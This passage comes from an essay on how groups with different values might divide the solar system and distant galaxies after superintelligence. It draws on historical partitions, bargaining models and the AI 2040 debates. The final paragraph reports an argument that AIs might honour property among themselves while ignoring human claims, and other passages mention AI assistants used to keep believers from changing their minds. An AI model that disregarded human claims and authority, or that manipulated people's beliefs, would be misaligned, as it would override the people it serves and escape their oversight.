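This advantage does not extend to Earth, which is full, or to places that several groups consider special. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that some groups may value the solar system for its own sake while others don't care where their resources are. That makes a trade easy. But if two groups both insist on the same place, as Israelis and Palestinians do over Jerusalem, there may be no number of distant galaxies that would persuade either to give it up.

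The solar system also matters because any expansion beyond it has to start there. *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay in Forethought's series, lists the chance to grab the solar system's unowned resources as a reason to take space governance seriously. According to *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, Earth's entire economic power could not compete with a Dyson swarm, a collection of satellites that would capture much of the Sun's energy. The first group to build one might be able to ignore any agreement about other galaxies. Groups would therefore have to settle who controls the nearest resources before they could rely on a division of the distant ones.

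Negotiators can also be wrong about which territory is empty. Millions of people lived in the lands that Spain and Portugal divided, but the treaty exempted only territory that already had a Christian ruler. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that even a very advanced society might not know in advance whether aliens had settled a distant galaxy. Negotiators also can't consult the people, biological or digital, who will live in each share.

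Abundance would reduce the pressure to fight, but only for some groups. A group that could do nearly everything it wanted with one galaxy would gain little by going to war for a second. Other goals have no such limit. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* argues that a thousand galaxies could keep a person alive roughly a thousand times as long as one galaxy could. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that some people may want more than their rivals have, however much that is. They expect groups with unlimited wants to compete for most of the universe, because everyone else will be satisfied with less.

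### People who want to leave

Every share would eventually contain people who disagreed with the group that owned it. Some would have changed their minds, and others would have been born there. They would be in much the same position as the minorities that partitions leave behind, even if every founding member had joined freely.

Alexander gave this problem more attention than any other. In his archipelago, an atheist lesbian born to conservative Christians can walk into a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out. UniGov destroys any city that tries to stop her. It also regulates how communities raise children and sends a teacher to tell every child about the other communities and how to reach them. The capital accepts anyone who has nowhere else to go.

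This scheme lets each community decide how much contact it has with outside ideas, but requires its children to learn about alternatives that their parents may consider evil. Where the two rules conflict, Alexander gives the children's class priority. A group that had crossed half the galaxy to escape such ideas would probably see the teacher as an invader.

People may also make little use of a right to leave. Alexander concedes that few Americans move to another state or apply to live in Canada for political reasons, although they can, because they have jobs, friends and families where they are. When many people do want to leave, their rulers have a reason to stop them, as East Germany did with the Berlin Wall. Leaving would be even harder in space, because the nearest star to the Sun is more than four light-years away. A digital person could travel as a signal, but only if whoever controlled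 the local computers agreed to send it.

A more basic problem is that a group might use AI to prevent its members from ever wanting to leave. In the comments on the scenario *AI 2040*, one reader doubted that any group of dogmatic settlers would hold the same beliefs for more than a few hundred years. Another replied that believers could tell their AI assistants to keep them faithful, and that the practice would spread as people competed to prove their devotion. Many of the Bengali Muslims who had supported Pakistan later wanted to leave it, which supports the first reader. But no government in 1947 could do what the second reader describes, so past changes of mind are weak evidence about a society that could.

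If values keep changing, groups will split, and the members who leave will need resources. UniGov can always offer them another empty island. But once every galaxy had an owner, their share would have to come from a reserve or from the group they were leaving. Taking it from the group would give the group a reason to treat its members well, but also a reason to keep them from leaving. Personal claims, like those in *AI 2040*, would make this simpler for the first generation, since people who left could take their claims with them. Their children would have nothing to take unless someone had set aside a share for people not yet born.

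### Questions left for later

The proposals differ on how much to settle at the start. *Carving up the future* warns against deciding too early, and Forethought would consider delaying the first probes until people had thought carefully about the nightwatchman's rules. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* favours leaving most resources unallocated, partly because people could correct mistakes between rounds of allocation. It would assign everything within 1,000 light-years now and each further 1,000-light-year shell later.

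Past partitions suggest that postponing a decision is dangerous, although it may be wise to learn more before deciding. India and Pakistan have fought repeatedly over Kashmir, which Radcliffe had no power to award when he drew their border. Spain and Portugal had a similar problem because their 1494 treaty drew a line through the Atlantic but did not specify where it ran on the other side of the globe. When both reached the Moluccas, the islands that produced the world's cloves, each claimed the islands were in its half. They settled the dispute in 1529, when Portugal paid Spain to give up its claim. France, England and the Netherlands had no part in either treaty and ignored both.

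Agreeing on a procedure for deciding later may not help if one side can block the procedure, as happened with the planned votes in Kashmir and Abyei, or if its terms are as vague as those of the Irish boundary commission. In Kashmir, armies also occupied the territory while its status was undecided, so the side that held the better part had little to gain from a decision.

Antarctica is a more hopeful example, and a closer analogy because it has no native population. Seven countries claim parts of it, and the claims of Britain, Argentina and Chile overlap. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze all the claims and banned military activity, and nobody has fought over the continent since. It helps that Antarctica has been expensive to exploit and that the treaty's members later banned mining. A galaxy that a single probe could industrialize would be much more tempting. Still, the treaty suggests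 groups can leave ownership open for decades if nobody gains an advantage by moving in first.

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, no country can claim sovereignty over the Moon or any other celestial body. Dividing galaxies among groups would therefore require new international law, or at least an agreement to interpret the treaty very loosely.

A staged release would fail if anyone could seize the later stages early. Forethought worries about this kind of race, in which groups burn stars to make their probes slightly faster because the first to arrive keeps everything. The nightwatchman it describes would forbid such races. Without a similar safeguard, dividing only the first 10 percent would leave the other 90 percent to whoever was fastest.

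### Equal shares and unequal growth

A division that is fair on the first day may not match the balance of power for long. Suppose two groups start with equal economies, and one grows by 3 percent a year and the other by 2 percent. After about 71 years, the first economy will be twice the size of the second. AI could make growth much faster. In *Introducing Plan A*, Alexander considers an America growing by 150 percent a year and a China growing by 100 percent, and calculates that America would be nine times bigger after ten years.

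| Yearly growth of the two groups | Ratio reaches 2 to 1 | Ratio reaches 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% and 2% | after 71 years | after 236 years |
| 150% and 100% | after 3 years | after 10 years |

Different values could produce different growth rates. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that people who care about the distant future tend to save more, and may have more children, than people who discount it. A group that wanted to preserve wilderness would build hardly any industry, and might then have to rely on the goodwill of neighbours that had built a great deal.

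However, a group can grow only until it uses its whole share. Suppose each group begins by using a millionth of its share. The faster one, growing at 3 percent, would reach the limit after about 467 years, when the slower one was using only about 1 percent of its share. The slower group would catch up after about 698 years. Before then, the faster group would be more than twice as strong as the slower one for nearly 600 years, and almost a hundred times as strong at the peak. Equal shares could thus lead to equal power in the end, if the weaker group survived that long.

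After a partition, one side may grow much stronger and attack, as Azerbaijan did in Nagorno-Karabakh. A promise not to exploit such a shift in power has the same commitment problem as a promise to protect a minority once it disarms, because the stronger side may later have no reason to keep it. In Alexander's account of the scenario, the United States and China deal with this by confining AI-driven growth to special zones that both can monitor. That might work between two governments on one planet, but it would be harder between colonies light-years apart, which would see each other's activity only years later.

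Countries' willingness to share might change most before any resources are divided, when one of them builds superintelligence. While nobody knows who will build it first, a country might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them. The winner would no longer have that reason to share. Rebels usually won a partition because they could hold territory by force or had a patron who could. Groups defined by their values may have neither an army nor a patron, so they would depend on the winner's generosity or on a deal made beforehand that binds the winner. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that if only a few people end up with power, most moral views will have nobody to bargain for them.

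### Caring about what happens across the line

Groups defined by their values are more likely than nations to object to what their neighbours do at home. A nationalist may be content once his people govern their own land, but someone who thinks torture is wrong usually thinks it is wrong everywhere, including in a galaxy that belongs to somebody else.

In a small model, two groups can split 100 units of resources equally or fight over them. War would destroy 20 units and give each group an even chance of taking the remaining 80. Each group gains 1 for each unit it uses and loses c for each unit its rival uses.

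Value of peace = 50 − 50c = 50(1 − c)

Value of war = ½ × 80 − ½ × 80c = 40(1 − c)

| Loss per unit the rival uses (c) | Peace is worth | War is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 20 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −25 | −20 |

The group prefers division to war as long as c is below 1. Above 1, it prefers war, even though it can expect to end up with fewer resources, because the fighting destroys things its rival would have used. With c at 1.5, it would even prefer a war that destroyed everything, which it values at 0, to peace, which it values at −25. The threshold stays at 1 however much the war destroys, so making war more destructive would not deter such a group.

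If only one of the groups cares this much, an unequal division can still keep the peace. A group with c at 1.5 would accept 52 units or more, since 52 − 48 × 1.5 = −20, the same as war. A rival with c at 0 would accept 40 units or more, so any split that gives the first group between 52 and 60 units suits both. If both groups have c at 1.5, no split of the 100 units suits both, because each needs at least 52.

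Allocating extra resources to the more easily offended group gives every group a reason to exaggerate how offended it is, and it also invites extortion. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does, gives her resources. In the model, she would be raising Bob's c on purpose. They think even a small amount of extortion could ruin much of the future's value, because on many moral views bad things count for more than good ones.

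Banning the worst practices may require less sacrifice than compensating those who object to them. Suppose a group does not mind how its rival uses 90 percent of its resources but loses 15 for each unit in the remaining tenth. Its average loss is 0.1 × 15 = 1.5 per unit, enough to make it prefer war. If the rival agreed to use that tenth for something else, the loss would fall to zero, and the rival would keep all 50 units. This is a moral trade in Ord's sense, and the rules against slavery and torture in *AI 2040* have the same purpose. Readers of the scenario objected that such rules are hard to define. The project acknowledges that advanced AI might have to work out their exact limits, including which experiences count as negative.

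Each side must also be able to check that the other is keeping its word. Ord calls this factual trust, and suggests that people could inspect each other's receipts or deposit money that they would lose by cheating. Forethought gives an example in which such checks fail. Earl on Earth runs computers that produce pleasure, which Andy in Andromeda values, and in return Andy runs copies of Earl. From outside, the two kinds of computer might look alike. Even if someone discovered that Andy was cheating, the news would take more than two million years to reach Earl, who would keep running the pleasure computers until then.

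Groups that want different things may do better by sharing resources than by dividing them. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who value only bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom could create a society of blissful, wise beings. Groups with similar values may find this harder. Two religions that worship different gods have less room to compromise with each other than either has with an environmentalist, since no act of worship can satisfy both religions.

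One reader of *AI 2040* compared dividing resources among groups with different values to Europe's wars of religion, but those wars didn't end simply because people agreed to live and let live. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg let the princes of the Holy Roman Empire choose Lutheranism or Catholicism for their own territories, and subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave. The settlement excluded Calvinists, and the two sides never agreed about what should happen to church lands when a bishop converted. It prevented a general war for more than sixty years, until the Thirty Years' War, which had religious and political causes and killed millions of people.

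The peace of 1648 revised the Peace of Augsburg by including the Calvinists and using the year 1624 as the standard for who held which church property. In most of the empire, rulers who changed their religion could no longer force their subjects to follow, and many dissenters gained some right to worship where they lived. Augsburg was a closer precedent for dividing territory by values than most modern partitions, but the 1648 peace relied less on separation and more on protecting minorities.

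### Whether shares would create new groups

If each recognised group received an equal share, groups would have a reason to split. With ten groups, each would get 10 percent. If one split in two, each of the eleven groups would get about 9 percent, and the two halves would together have about 18 percent. The others could respond by splitting too, until each original group's combined share was back to about 10 percent but many more leaders had a share. Fearon's argument that rewarding rebels produces more rebels would also apply here, although groups could qualify for a share without violence.

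Dividing resources by population would remove the advantage of splitting but reward groups for growing. One reader of *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* thought people would break any such system by cloning themselves, or by having many children and making sure they shared their parents' values. The reply was that a person and all their clones could count as one person. That rule would not cover children, and it might be hard to decide how far two digital copies must diverge before they count as two people.

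Limiting claims to people who were alive on a past date would be harder to cheat, because nobody could create new claimants in response. The peace of 1648 also used a past date, set 24 years earlier so that no later conquest could count. But a fixed date excludes everyone born after it, who might soon be the great majority. Reserving a share for later generations would bring back the incentive to have more children.

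Shares based on power would be more dangerous than either method, because people who expect to divide the future according to bargaining strength will spend the crucial years competing for position instead of cooperating to reduce the risks of AI. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue* reports that the AI Futures Project recognizes this danger, but argues that the project's own plan would have a similar effect, because people who expect their wealth to turn into galaxies will try to get rich before superintelligence arrives. The project proposes reserving 10 percent of resources for people who behaved altruistically, but the essay suggests that this would change little and that people would find ways to fake altruism.

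Whether people may sell their shares also affects which groups survive. The essay draws a comparison with Russia in the 1990s, when ordinary citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people gained control of the economy. It proposes banning such sales for space resources. Another reader of *AI 2040* doubted that many people would sell, since there might not be enough money on Earth to buy them out. A complete ban would prevent concentration, but it would also rule out exchanges like the one in which a majority gives up distant galaxies it hardly values. Banning sales for money but letting people swap regions might preserve some of both benefits, though the rich would look for ways around the ban.

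### What history cannot answer

Much depends on whether attack or defence is easier across interstellar distances, and we can't learn which from past wars. Posen treats this as the central question for any two groups without a common government, but his evidence concerns villages, roads and artillery. Forethought considers a universe in which defence is much easier, so that each star or galaxy could govern itself without fear of conquest. Outsiders could not then stop a group from torturing its own inhabitants, whereas India could invade East Pakistan in 1971 when the Pakistani army was killing people there. If attack were easier, a group might strike first out of fear, even if it had no objection to how its neighbour lived.

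There is also no precedent for a weapon that could destroy everyone, including its user. Forethought mentions triggering vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path. Physicists do not know whether anyone could cause it. If someone could, borders would protect nobody, and one reckless group among billions could destroy everyone.

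Many peace agreements failed because the parties could not bind themselves to keep them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could also solve this problem by enabling "iron-clad contracts". A group could perhaps build an AI that was unable to break a treaty and let its rivals inspect the design. Past treaties are weak evidence of how well that would work, because the governments that signed them could always change their minds.

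Finally, people might have no say in the division. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that AIs might recognise property among themselves but ignore human claims, just as people ignore the boundaries that dogs mark on trees. It adds that an AI that cared about humanity's interests would have no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that existed when it arrived. In the comments, Alexander replied that an AI might keep following its developers' written instructions and national law, in which case money and property could survive. The partitions of the past century were all between people who could fight, bargain or flee, and who did not have to consider what a far more capable third party wanted.
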